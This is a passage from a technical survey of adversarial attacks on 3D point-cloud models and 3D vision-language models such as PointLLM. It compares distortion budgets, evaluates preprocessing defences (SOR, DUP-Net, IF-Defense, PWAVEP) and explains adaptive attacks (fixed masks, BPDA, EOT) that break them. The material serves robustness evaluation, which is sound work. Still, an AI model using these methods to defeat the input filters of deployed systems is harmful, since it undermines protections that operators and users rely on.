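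All these changes are easy for someone who can edit the file. An attacker who tampers with the real mug can't place thousands of points one by one. The scanner samples different points each time, adds noise and misses hidden surfaces, so a change to the mug has to work across many possible scans. An attacker who interferes with the sensor faces other limits, such as where a laser can create false points.

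Shi and colleagues experimented on digital point clouds, though they suggest that moving only 36 points could help with physical attacks. Liu and Hu also worked with digital scans. Their planted object looks more practical, because anyone can leave a bag or a bin in a room, but their optimisation changed the object by a Hausdorff distance of only 0.001 to 0.003. If the unit is the metre, as is usual for room scans, that is 1 to 3 millimetres, which a depth camera may not capture.

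Much of the damage may come from the object's mere presence. Liu and Hu's tables can't rule this out because they don't include the accuracy with an unoptimised object in the same place. Optimisation does seem to contribute, since using 200 sample scenes instead of 100 lowered the best model's overall accuracy from 26.2% to 16.0%. But swapping the object for two others made little difference, with accuracy between 13.6% and 16.0%. The small Hausdorff distance also covers only the change to the planted object, not its addition to the room.

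Some physical changes don't fit a limit on how far points can move. Turning a mug upside down moves nearly every point a long way without changing the mug's shape, so an evaluator would have to state which rotations are allowed. Ruan and colleagues report in *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2025) that real-world 3D variations can severely reduce the performance of vision-language models.

### How to measure the size of a change

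Each common distance measure leaves something out:

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ norm | Largest change to any coordinate | How many points moved |
| $\ell_2$ norm | Length of the whole displacement, over all points | Whether one point moved far or many moved slightly |
| Number of points ($\ell_0$) | How many points changed | How far they moved |
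| Chamfer distance | Average or total distance to the nearest neighbour in the other cloud | A few stray points, which hardly affect the average |
| Hausdorff distance | Largest distance to the nearest neighbour in the other cloud | Whether one point or thousands lie that far away |
| Curvature standard deviation | Uneven bending of the surface within small regions | Smooth stretching or bending of the whole object |

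The $\ell_2$ norm also depends on the number of points. If all 8,192 points of the mug move by 0.01, the norm is $0.01 \times \sqrt{8192} \approx 0.91$. The same movement in a cloud of 1,024 points gives 0.32, so an $\ell_2$ budget from one study may be far too strict or too loose for another.

Chamfer and Hausdorff distances also don't capture colour changes in coloured point clouds. If a blue point and a white point on the mug swap places, the set of positions stays the same, so both distances are zero even though the colouring has changed.

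Even the name of a measure isn't enough. Arya and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both define the Hausdorff distance in two directions:

$$D_H(X,Y)=\max\Big\{\max_{x\in X}\min_{y\in Y}\|x-y\|_2,\;\max_{y\in Y}\min_{x\in X}\|x-y\|_2\Big\}$$

Naderi and Bajić measure distance in only one direction and square the result, which turns 0.1 into 0.01. Their formula starts from the original points, but they describe the reverse. With the formula, adding a point far from the mug gives a distance of zero, because every original point is still there. The version they describe would instead give zero if the whole handle were deleted, because every remaining point matches an original one. An evaluation should print the exact formula its code uses.

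The choice of distortion measure can change which attack looks more efficient. Liu and Cheung measure an attack's efficiency by dividing the change in caption score by the curvature deviation. For targeted attacks on PointLLM, this gives 0.88 for the vision attack and 1.09 for the caption attack. Dividing by the Chamfer distance (in hundredths) instead gives 0.67 and 0.37, which makes the vision attack look more efficient. The order also reverses for GPT4Point.

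### Why defences need a fixed budget

A test of a defence should fix the attacker's budget in advance and let the attacker do as much damage as possible within it. The same limit then applies with and without the defence, so any fall in the success rate comes from the defence or from the attack's failure to deal with it. A search like Liu and Cheung's does not set a common limit, because it adjusts the distortion penalty for each object.

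Attacks that minimise distortion can also make a defence look stronger than it is. They search for the smallest change that turns the answer from "mug" to something else, so a filter that shifts a few points may restore the right answer almost by accident. An attacker allowed to move points by up to 0.1 has no reason to stop at 0.01, and could use the rest of that limit to make the wrong answer more stable.

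An attack budget is a maximum, and the strongest attack may not use all of it. When Arya and colleagues added 100 points, doubling the distance limit from 0.05 to 0.1 raised success against undefended PointNet from 77.6% to 99.5%. The same change lowered success against PointNet with SOR from 31.8% to 9.5%, probably because points farther from the surface are easier to filter out. A larger limit can't make the attacker weaker, since the points could have stayed within 0.05. Arya and colleagues therefore compare attacks by their best result across the limits.

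The main argument for perceptual constraints is that a fixed limit doesn't reliably predict what people notice. A movement of 0.02 may be obvious on the smooth side of a mug and invisible on a spiky plant. Liu and Cheung argue that limiting only the budget, as researchers usually do with images, can't rule out implausible shapes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, make a related criticism, arguing that objects need different amounts of change and that points within an object differ in importance. Nine of the ten attacks they compared fooled PointNet on at least 99.9% of ModelNet40 objects, so success rates alone would have hidden almost all of the 55-fold difference in Chamfer distance.

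Their own method gives larger steps to points with larger gradients and adjusts the overall step size for each object. It still limits the $\ell_\infty$ change to 0.16, so the two approaches are compatible.

Perceptual constraints matter more when a person will look at the point cloud. A designer may open a 3D file and notice a dented mug, but a robot will usually process its scan without a person checking it. Liu and Cheung also found that smoothing weakens targeted attacks, so a defence tested only against smooth attacks may fail against rough ones. The main test should therefore use a fixed budget and report Chamfer distance and curvature deviation alongside it. People should also check a sample of the altered objects to confirm that each is still recognisable as the same kind of object.

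### What a budget of 0.1 means

An evaluator can't convert Inflate3D's limit of 0.1 to a physical size without knowing the scale of the point cloud. *Pedestrian Detection in 3D Point Clouds using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a common way to normalise clouds for the classifier PointNet++. The method subtracts the mean position from every point, then divides by the distance to the farthest point, so the object fits in a sphere of radius 1. Chen and colleagues fit each object into a unit cube instead.

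An evaluator should run the target model's loading code on a few objects and check that the mean is 0 and the largest distance is 1. It also matters whether the limit applies before or after normalisation, because if an attacker moves one point out to a distance of 2 before normalisation, normalisation shrinks the rest of the object to about half its size.

Suppose the check succeeds and the cloud has 8,192 points. Arya and colleagues give the average distance between nearest neighbours as about 0.05 in normalised clouds of 1,024 points. On a surface, this spacing shrinks with the square root of the number of points. With eight times as many points it is about

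$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.018$$

A limit of 0.1 is five to six times this spacing. If the points lie at random on a smooth surface, each has roughly 20 to 25 others within that distance. Every point can therefore move well past its closest neighbours, and many can end up in different patches. Because $\ell_\infty$ limits each coordinate separately, a diagonal move can reach $0.1 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 0.17$.

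On an object one metre long whose farthest point is 50 cm from its centre, the limit of 0.1 is 5 cm along each axis, or almost 9 cm diagonally, while neighbouring points are about 0.9 cm apart. Chen and colleagues' limit of 0.16 would be 16 cm on the same object if their cube has sides of length 1. Shi and colleagues scale every object to radius 1, which makes an aeroplane and a guitar the same size, but they still label their distances as metres.

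For a 10 cm mug, a limit of 0.1 is about 5 mm. Many mugs have walls thinner than that, so an attack could move points from the outside to the inside. A limit of 0.02, which is close to the typical spacing between points, is 1 mm on the mug and 1 cm on the one-metre object. A model that fails at 0.02 has a more serious problem than one that fails only at 0.1, so an evaluation should report results at both limits.

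## How do preprocessing defences clean a point cloud, and what have tests of them shown?

A preprocessing defence filters, resamples or rebuilds a point cloud before the model receives it. The model stays the same, so anyone who runs PointLLM could add such a defence in front of its encoder without retraining. Researchers developed these methods for point-cloud classifiers, where they often restore most of the accuracy that an attack destroys. The methods helped much less in the two studies of 3D VLMs. Nearly all of this evidence comes from static attacks, in which the attacker computes the altered cloud on the undefended model and the defence then processes it.

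### Removing points: SRS and SOR

Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes points at random. In *DUP-Net*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) deleted 500 of each object's 1,024 points. An attack often depends on the combined positions of many points, so deleting about half the points can make it fail, while an object such as a mug keeps its overall shape.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes isolated points. For each point $x_i$, it computes the mean distance $d_i$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours. It then takes the average $\bar d$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these values over the whole cloud, and keeps only the points for which

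$$d_i < \bar d + \alpha\,\sigma$$

Zhou and colleagues set $k=2$ and $\alpha=1.1$. Suppose an object consists of five points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker adds a stray point at 8. The mean distances to the two nearest neighbours are 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1.5 for the object's points and 4.5 for the stray point. These six values have an average of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so the threshold is $1.75 + 1.1 \times 1.25 = 3.125$. SOR therefore deletes the stray point and keeps the object.

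If the attacker adds three stray points, at 8, 8.5 and 9, each has two close neighbours, so their mean distances are only 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75. The average over all eight points is 1, and the threshold drops to about 1.36. SOR keeps all three strays and deletes the points at 0 and 4, the two ends of the real object. The filter measures how isolated a point is, so it can miss points that are close together even if they lie far from the object. It can also miss points that the attacker moves along the surface.

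Zhou and colleagues describe in their text trimming points on both sides of the average, which would also delete the stray at 8.5, but their formula and algorithm have only the upper limit.

SOR also removes points from clean clouds, because it sets the threshold relative to each cloud's own spread. If the mean distances followed a normal distribution, $\alpha=1.1$ would remove about 14% of the points from an unaltered mug.

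In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a C&W attack that moved points cut PointNet's accuracy from 88.3% to 0.7%. SRS raised it to 64.7% and SOR to 81.4%, but they lowered accuracy on clean objects to 83.0% and 86.5% respectively. Neither filter helped when the attack deleted 200 important points. Accuracy was 39.1% without a defence, 35.1% with SRS and 36.8% with SOR, since removing more points adds to the damage.

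### Adding points: DUP-Net

DUP-Net runs SOR and then passes the remaining points to PU-Net, an upsampling network. PU-Net learns from patches of 3D models to produce a denser, more even set of points on the same surface. One part of its training loss keeps the new points close to the surface, and another pushes them apart. For ModelNet40, it turned 1,024 points into 2,048.

SOR provides most of the protection against attacks that move points. Against the same C&W attack, PU-Net alone reached 23.9%, SOR alone 81.4% and the two together 84.5%. The upsampler is more useful after an attack that deletes points, because it fills some of the gaps. With 200 points missing, PU-Net alone reached 48.1% and the full DUP-Net 43.7%. Zhou and colleagues also argue that DUP-Net is hard to attack because SOR's selection step isn't differentiable, though later attackers found ways around this.

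Upsampling can make some models much less accurate, even on clean objects. *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that DUP-Net lowered the accuracy of the classifier DGCNN on clean ModelNet40 objects from 90.1% to 54.2%. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reports almost the same drop and explains that DGCNN builds its features from each point's nearest neighbours, which change when the cloud becomes denser. PointLLM's encoder also groups nearest neighbours into patches. If the total number of points doubles and the number of points per patch stays fixed, each patch covers about half as much of the mug's surface as it did in training.

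### Rebuilding the surface: IF-Defense

IF-Defense tries to recover the object's original surface. It first applies SOR, then a network compresses the remaining points into a short code and uses it to estimate how likely any position in space is to lie inside the object. The surface is where this probability crosses a set value, which was 0.2 in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Because the network was trained only on clean shapes, it tends to predict a plausible surface even when the input is noisy or incomplete.

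A simple version of the defence builds a mesh from the predicted surface and samples new points from it. This can lose thin parts. In one example the network missed the legs of a chair, and PointNet classified the result as a monitor. The better version keeps the input points and moves them over 200 optimisation steps to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_G + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_G$ pulls points towards the predicted surface, $\mathcal{L}_D$ pushes close neighbours apart, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the network misses a chair leg, $\mathcal{L}_G$ exerts almost no pull on the leg's points, because the predicted probability is nearly constant around them, so the leg is preserved. $\mathcal{L}_G$ presumably exerts almost no pull on an attacker's stray point in empty space either, so SOR has to remove it.

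When an attack deleted 200 points, every version of IF-Defense raised PointNet's accuracy from 40.2% to between 64.6% and 66.9%, while SOR raised it to only 42.6%. Wu and colleagues also designed an attack to distort the surface that IF-Defense predicts. This attack cut the accuracy of four classifiers to between 60% and 66% when they used the most resistant version of the defence, compared with 88% to 89% on clean objects.

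Those clean figures come from classifiers that Wu and colleagues had retrained on a mixture of original and cleaned clouds. Without retraining, the defence lowered clean accuracy by up to 5%. The loss was larger on ScanObjectNN, a set of noisy and incomplete real scans, where Jung and colleagues found that IF-Defense lowered PointNet's clean accuracy from 80.4% to 43.3%. Wu and colleagues trained the surface network on complete digital models, so it probably handles incomplete scans poorly.

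### Filtering with graph wavelets: PWAVEP

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, introduced a filter that needs no training and no clean data. It connects each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, which turns the cloud into a graph with a set of links $\mathcal{E}$. The points' $x$-coordinates then form a signal $h$ with one value per point, and the $y$- and $z$-coordinates form two more. The sum

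$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}} (h_i-h_j)^2$$

is small if the signal changes little between neighbours. Such a signal has mostly low frequencies, like the gentle curve of a mug's side. Single points that stick out of the surface add high frequencies. A graph wavelet transform separates the smooth background from finer variations at several scales, and it also records where on the object each variation occurs.

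PWAVEP gives every point a risk score with two parts. The first is how sensitive the model's loss is to fine variations at that point, computed from the model's gradients with its current answer as the label. The second is the squared difference between the point's mean distance to its neighbours and the average, so both isolated and unusually crowded points score highly.

The filter does not change the 90% of points with the lowest scores. For the next 9%, it zeroes the fine-scale component that has the largest gradient and reconstructs the cloud. It then deletes the 1% with the highest scores. On a PointLLM input of 8,192 points, it would smooth about 737 points and delete about 82.

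Li and colleagues tested PWAVEP on four classifiers, two datasets and five attacks. Accuracy under attack was between 0% and 9.4% without a defence. PWAVEP raised it to between 66.5% and 89.8% on ModelNet40, and to between 72.9% and 98.7% on ShapeNet. It did best in 29 of the 40 comparisons with five other methods, including a diffusion-based purifier, and lowered accuracy on clean objects by only about 1%.

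These results are strong, but the attackers, who knew the classifier and the dataset, computed all five attacks on the classifier without the filter. Li and colleagues also didn't test a 3D VLM. Using PWAVEP with one would take a lot of computation if its score used the token loss, because PWAVEP would then have to backpropagate through the language model for every input.

PWAVEP also depends on attackers preferring high frequencies. Li and colleagues argue that fine variations are harder to notice, and tested this by putting changes of equal total size into ten frequency bands. The earth mover's distance, which measures how much movement it takes to turn one cloud into another, fell as the frequency rose, but the Chamfer distance stayed almost constant. An attacker limited by Chamfer distance could therefore switch to lower frequencies, which PWAVEP mostly leaves unchanged, with little increase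 in that distance.

The results for HiT-ADV, the classifier attack whose smoothing Liu and Cheung borrowed, fit this concern. PWAVEP's accuracy was lowest against HiT-ADV in seven of the eight combinations of classifier and dataset.

### How much the choice of attack matters

Jung and colleagues compared the older defences against eleven attacks. The table shows PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40, on clean objects and under four of these attacks. "Basic C&W" moves points but does little to limit outliers, while "KNN" penalises points that move away from their neighbours.

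| Defence | Clean | Basic C&W | KNN | HiT-ADV | Deleted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 36.1% |
| SRS | 86.1% | 79.7% | 29.7% | 17.7% | 34.6% |
| SOR | 86.3% | 85.4% | 65.3% | 16.7% | 38.6% |
| DUP-Net | 85.5% | 84.8% | 75.3% | 31.1% | 44.6% |
| IF-Defense | 84.8% | 84.2% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 58.3% |

SOR seems to stop basic C&W almost completely, but it is nearly useless against HiT-ADV, probably because smoothing produces few isolated points. SOR averages 65.8% over all eleven attacks, but this is a poor measure of its security because a real attacker would choose HiT-ADV.

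Results for the same attack also depend on the set-up. Li and colleagues also tested SOR against HiT-ADV on PointNet and ModelNet40, but measured 59.6% rather than 16.7%. Differences in attack strength or filter settings could explain the gap.

Jung and colleagues' own defence, APC, is a small network that learns to move altered points back. It averaged 84.7% on PointNet, but it was trained on HiT-ADV, KNN and deleted points, so only the other eight attacks were unseen in training. When they trained APC on a single attack, it reached 86.2% against that attack and 74.8% against the others.

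The label "white-box" can be misleading in this literature. Jung and colleagues describe untargeted white-box attacks as the upper bound of attack strength, but their attacker has full access only to the classifier. Zhou and colleagues use the same label, although they say their attackers "are not aware of the points-removal layer". Wu and colleagues more accurately call such tests grey-box.

### Tests on 3D vision-language models

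Liu and Cheung passed their finished adversarial clouds through SRS, SOR and DUP-Net. The table shows how often their untargeted attacks succeeded. They tested DUP-Net only on ModelNet40.

| Model and attack | Dataset | No defence | SRS | SOR | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, vision | ModelNet40 | 85.4% | 82.8% | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| PointLLM, vision | Objaverse | 91.4% | 89.3% | 90.8% | – |
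| PointLLM, caption | ModelNet40 | 82.6% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.4% |
| PointLLM, caption | Objaverse | 69.7% | 60.5% | 67.3% | – |
| GPT4Point, vision | ModelNet40 | 92.9% | 89.4% | 91.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT4Point, vision | Objaverse | 93.7% | 87.5% | 91.1% | – |
| GPT4Point, caption | ModelNet40 | 91.7% | 88.3% | 90.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT4Point, caption | Objaverse | 78.2% | 75.3% | 78.0% | – |

SOR never lowered the success rate by more than 2.6 percentage points. DUP-Net helped most, lowering it by 5 to 11 points, but the attacks still succeeded on at least 72% of objects. Targeted attacks had low success rates to begin with, and SOR and DUP-Net lowered them by 1 to 4 points.

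This is a static test, because the attack was optimised against the model without the filters. The clouds that got through the filters were therefore not designed to do so. Smoothing may have helped them by accident, as HiT-ADV's results on PointNet suggest.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test with Inflate3D, their attack that lengthens answers. Its loss doesn't include the filters either. The table gives PointLLM's average answer length in tokens, along with two controls that involve no optimisation.

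| Input | Objaverse | ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.8 | 14.8 |
| 10% of points deleted at random | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| Random noise | 20.6 | 22.8 |
| Inflate3D | 127.5 | 45.9 |
| Inflate3D, then SRS | 64.5 | 23.9 |
| Inflate3D, then SOR | 62.5 | 24.3 |
| Inflate3D, then DUP-Net | 62.6 | 23.2 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack remains highly effective after filtering. This holds on Objaverse, where answers were still more than three times as long as normal. But on ModelNet40, the filtered attack produced answers about as long as those produced by random noise, so little of its specific effect may have survived.

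The three filters work in different ways, but the average answer lengths they produce on each dataset are within two tokens of each other. The few very long answers that Inflate3D causes could explain this. If filtering shortened just three of the 100 Objaverse answers from the 2,048-token cap to normal length, the average would fall by about 61 tokens, close to the observed fall of 63 to 65.

The energy figures for the filtered runs are harder to trust. Dividing energy by response time gives an average power of 70 to 80 watts for PointLLM with clean or unfiltered adversarial clouds, but about 230 watts with filtered ones. The filtered runs also took much less time per token. Sun and colleagues probably measured the filtered runs under different conditions. Their claim that energy use stays more than five times as high after filtering therefore needs checking.

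### The missing clean baseline

Neither study reports how the filters affect the models' answers to unaltered clouds, so readers cannot tell how much of the remaining damage comes from the attack and how much from the filter.

Liu and Cheung attacked only objects that the model had recognised without a filter. If SRS removes so many points that PointLLM no longer recognises a mug, this counts as a successful attack, even if the attacker's changes had no effect. The fall in the attack's success rate from 85.4% to 82.8% could therefore be the net result of two larger, opposing effects. For example, if the filter restored recognition of 10% of the objects on which the attack had worked and prevented recognition of 40% of the others, the success rate would be 82.7%.

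Jung and colleagues' results on real scans show how large this error can get. PointNet recognised 80.4% of the clean objects without a defence and 43.3% with IF-Defense, so the defence alone made it fail on at least 46% of the objects it had first recognised. Under Liu and Cheung's counting rule, an attack that left every object unchanged would therefore have a success rate of at least 46%.

Their main conclusion about untargeted attacks holds despite this problem. The filtered system still gave wrong answers for most of the attacked objects, so the filters didn't protect it. The problem affects the targeted results less, since a filter would rarely cause the system to label a mug as the attacker's chosen category by chance.

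The missing baseline matters more for answer length, because deleting even 10% of the points at random makes PointLLM's answers longer (see the token counts above). SRS also deletes points at random, possibly many more of them. Sun and colleagues say they followed Zhou and colleagues' protocol, which deletes 500 of 1,024 points. On a cloud of 8,192 points, this could mean deleting either 500 points (6%) or the same share as in the protocol (4,000 points). Liu and Cheung give no filter settings.

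DUP-Net's upsampler produces only positions, so anyone using it on coloured objects must choose a colour for each new point. A poor choice could change PointLLM's answer. Sun and colleagues used DUP-Net on Objaverse without explaining how they chose the colours.

An evaluator can fix the problem with little extra work by running the model on clean and attacked point clouds of the same objects, with and without the filter, and reporting all four results.

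### Why a failed static attack proves so little

A defended model is robust on an object only if no change within the budget makes it fail. Each attack tries just a few of those changes. For every attack $a$ that stays within the budget,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack } a$$

If a static attack succeeds, that is therefore good evidence that the defence is weak, provided the model answers correctly when the original, unattacked object goes through the same defence. A failed static attack shows only that one set of changes, chosen without regard to the defence, did not work.

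Three stray points got past SOR in the worked example above because they were close enough together. In Jung and colleagues' tests, PointNet with SOR kept 84.3% accuracy against an attack that added clusters of points, but that attack was not designed to search for arrangements that evade the filter.

The same reasoning applies to the tests on 3D VLMs. Liu and Cheung's high success rates are evidence against SRS, SOR and DUP-Net, and an attacker who planned for these filters could only do better. Sun and colleagues' test produced shorter answers after filtering, but that doesn't show that the filters protect a model. In a separate experiment, they computed Inflate3D directly on Objaverse clouds of 4,096 points, and PointLLM's answers averaged 140.7 tokens. If their SRS filter also left about half of the 8,192 points, the smaller number of points doesn't explain why answers shortened to 64.5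 tokens after filtering. More likely, they shortened because the attacker hadn't prepared for the missing points.

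## Why must the attack take the defence into account, and how is such an attack built?

An attacker who meets a filter will look for changes that survive it, so testing the filter with an attack that ignores it can make it look far more effective than it is. In the clearest example for point clouds, a classifier defended by DUP-Net had 84.5% accuracy against an attack designed for the classifier alone, but 0% against an attack designed for the defence and classifier together.

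### What makes an attack adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified. The attacker uses everything known about the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender later changes the defence, the evaluator has to build a new attack.

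"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, where adversarial inputs still exist but gradient attacks fail to find them because the gradients are missing or misleading. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the broken defences cleaned images before classification, for example by compressing them or dropping random pixels and filling the gaps. Its best versions had kept more than 60% accuracy in the developers' tests. The adaptive attack reduced this to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget the developers had considered.

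Athalye and colleagues trace the masking to three causes, all of which have parallels in the point-cloud defences from the previous section. A step without a useful derivative, such as SOR's threshold, interrupts the gradient. Random choices, such as those in SRS, make the gradient from any single run unreliable. Long chains of computation can make gradients vanish or explode, which could happen in IF-Defense's 200 optimisation steps.

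By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an attack described as adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen of these defences and defeated them all, reducing accuracy substantially below the reported figures. Many developers had reused an attack that had defeated an older defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, so running a standard package isn't enough to make a test adaptive.

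Static attacks sometimes do almost as well as adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues compared ten attacks on classifiers protected by SOR. JGBA, which builds an approximation of SOR into its gradient, succeeded on about 98% of objects in both datasets. 3D-Adv, a basic C&W attack that does not account for the filter, reached 89 to 90%. In Jung and colleagues' tests, however, basic C&W had almost no effect on classifiers behind SOR.

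### How DUP-Net went from 84.5% to zero

DUP-Net runs SOR, then the upsampling network PU-Net, then a classifier. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) tests DUP-Net against three C&W attacks, each including more of the pipeline in the gradient than the last. The table shows the remaining accuracy on ModelNet40.

| C&W attack aimed at | PointNet alone | PointNet with upsampler | Full DUP-Net | Mean $\ell_2$ distortion |
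|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean objects) | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet alone | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet with upsampler | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

Every attack succeeded completely against the system it was aimed at. The upsampler is an ordinary differentiable network, so including it took no special technique. SOR was the only real obstacle, and Sun, Koenig and colleagues got past it by treating it as a fixed mask. With $d_i$ as a point's mean distance to its neighbours and $\bar d + \alpha\sigma$ as SOR's threshold, the mask is

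$$\mathcal{M}(x_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_i < \bar d + \alpha\sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let $g$ be SOR, $p$ the upsampler and $f$ the classifier. At the current cloud $\hat X$, the attack uses the gradient

$$\nabla_{x_i}(f \circ p \circ g)(X)\Big|_{x_i=\hat x_i} \approx \nabla_{x_i}(f \circ p)(X)\Big|_{x_i=\hat x_i \cdot \mathcal{M}(\hat x_i)}$$

At each step, the attacker runs the real filter to see which points it keeps, then computes the gradient for those points through the rest of the pipeline. After moving them, the attacker runs the filter again, because the new positions may have changed which points it keeps.

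Despite the "≈", this gradient is exact for the surviving points as long as no point crosses the threshold, because SOR doesn't move the points it keeps. It omits the effect of a point crossing the threshold. A deleted point also receives no gradient, so it stays where it is, and it stays deleted unless the threshold rises or its neighbours move closer.

Code that implements the formula should select the surviving points by index, because multiplying a point's coordinates by zero moves it to the origin instead of deleting it. In PointLLM, points moved to the centre of a mug this way could form a patch of their own, and the attack would then be optimised against an object that the real system never receives.

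The attack on the full pipeline needed about twice as much distortion as the attack on PointNet alone (last column of the table), which complicates the comparison. If the clouds had 1,024 points, the typical movement per point rose from $0.77/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.024$ to $1.62/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.051$, which is about the usual spacing between neighbours at that density. Sun, Koenig and colleagues say that people can barely tell the altered clouds apart, but they support this with pictures rather than a test. Judging by the C&W results alone, DUP-Net might still stop an attacker with a tight $\ell_2$ limit.

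Their PGD results remove most of this doubt. Untargeted PGD with 200 steps reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01, 0.8% at 0.05 and 0% at 0.075. Even if every coordinate moves by the full 0.01, the $\ell_2$ distortion is only $0.01 \times \sqrt{3 \times 1024} \approx 0.55$, less than any of the C&W averages. The C&W attack was targeted, which is harder and may explain why it needed more distortion.

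The paper does not make clear which network the PGD attacks targeted. Its table lists a target for each C&W attack but none for PGD, and the text calls the PGD attacks "adaptive" in one place and "naïve" in another. At a limit of 0.01, accuracy was 7.1% for PointNet alone, 5.9% with the upsampler and 5.4% for the full pipeline. An attack aimed at PointNet alone should have been most effective against that network, so these figures suggest that the target was the full pipeline. But the gaps are small, and DUP-Net also lowers accuracy on clean objects by two percentage points, which could explain them. If the target was PointNet alone, DUP-Net is weaker still, because a static attack was enough to break it.

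The same trick should help against IF-Defense, which also starts with SOR.

### Attacking the defence's own signal

GvG-PointNet++ builds its defence into the classifier. It divides the object into local regions, and for each region it predicts a "gather vector" that should point to the centre of the whole object. If the predicted centre lies more than 0.08 from the real one, the classifier discards that region's features. The idea is that the vector from an altered region will usually point to the wrong place.

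Its developers tested it with PGD on the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$, which gives no gradient through the discarded regions. But the network also has a training loss for the gather vectors. With $c_i$ as the centre predicted from region $i$ and $c_g$ as the real one, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gather}} = \sum_i \|c_i - c_g\|_1$$

Sun, Koenig and colleagues used this loss in two opposite ways. One attack maximises

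$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gather}}$$

which makes the classification wrong while keeping the gather vectors accurate, so the altered regions stay in use. They searched for $\beta$ in ten rounds. The other attack maximises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gather}}$ alone, so that the defence throws away too many regions to recognise what is left. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

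| Loss the attack maximises | $\ell_\infty$ limit 0.01 | $\ell_\infty$ limit 0.05 | $\ell_2$, $\delta=0.08$ | $\ell_2$, $\delta=0.32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ | 30.6% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 15.4% |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ | 20.1% | 2.2% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gather}}$ | 17.9% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 2.7% |

The paper's claim of 100% attack success holds only at the larger $\ell_\infty$ limits, since the defence kept 17.9% accuracy at 0.01. The $\ell_2$ attacks gained the most from knowing about the defence. Their $\delta$ is the allowed root-mean-square change per coordinate, and 0.32 is very large for an object that spans −1 to 1. The 15.4% that survived the ordinary attack at $\delta = 0.32$ therefore reflects a poor attack more than a good defence.

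Maximising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gather}}$ makes the defence itself cause the damage, and an attacker could try something similar with SOR. Because $d_i$ changes smoothly as points move, the attacker could increase $d_i$ for the points on a mug's handle until SOR deletes them. An attacker who uses the fixed mask can't find this attack, because the gradient then ignores changes in which points SOR keeps.

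### BPDA: a substitute gradient

The fixed mask is a relative of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced for steps without a useful derivative. The attack runs the real defence $g$ forwards, but uses the derivative of a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. If the defence barely changes its input, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest substitute is the identity function, and the gradient becomes

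$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Suppose a defence rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.01. Moving a point from 0.502 to 0.503 changes nothing, because both values round to 0.50, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD would not move the point. If the attack instead treats rounding as the identity function when computing gradients, it computes how the model's output would change if the rounded value of 0.50 increased slightly. If an increase would help the attack, it raises the original coordinate, which after enough steps passes 0.505 and rounds to 0.51.

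The substitute should replace the defence only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in both directions either didn't work or was many times less effective, since the attack then optimises against the substitute rather than the real defence. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are approximate.

The identity works as a substitute for image defences because cleaning an image leaves the number of pixels unchanged. A filter that deletes points returns a shorter list, so the attack has to record which input point each output point came from. The identity is easier to use with the better version of IF-Defense, which moves the points left after SOR instead of replacing them. If a defence samples entirely new points from a rebuilt surface, its output points don't correspond to input points, and the attack needs a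 different substitute.

### EOT: averaging over random draws

If the defence deletes points at random, a displacement that works for one selection may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises the average result instead. Let $g_r$ be the defence with random draw $r$ and $L$ the loss. Then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)))\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f(g_r(x)))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f(g_{r_j}(x))\big)$$

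At every step, the attack runs the defence $n$ times with new random draws and averages the $n$ gradients. PGD must average them before applying the sign function, because otherwise a draw with a tiny gradient would count as much as one with a large gradient.

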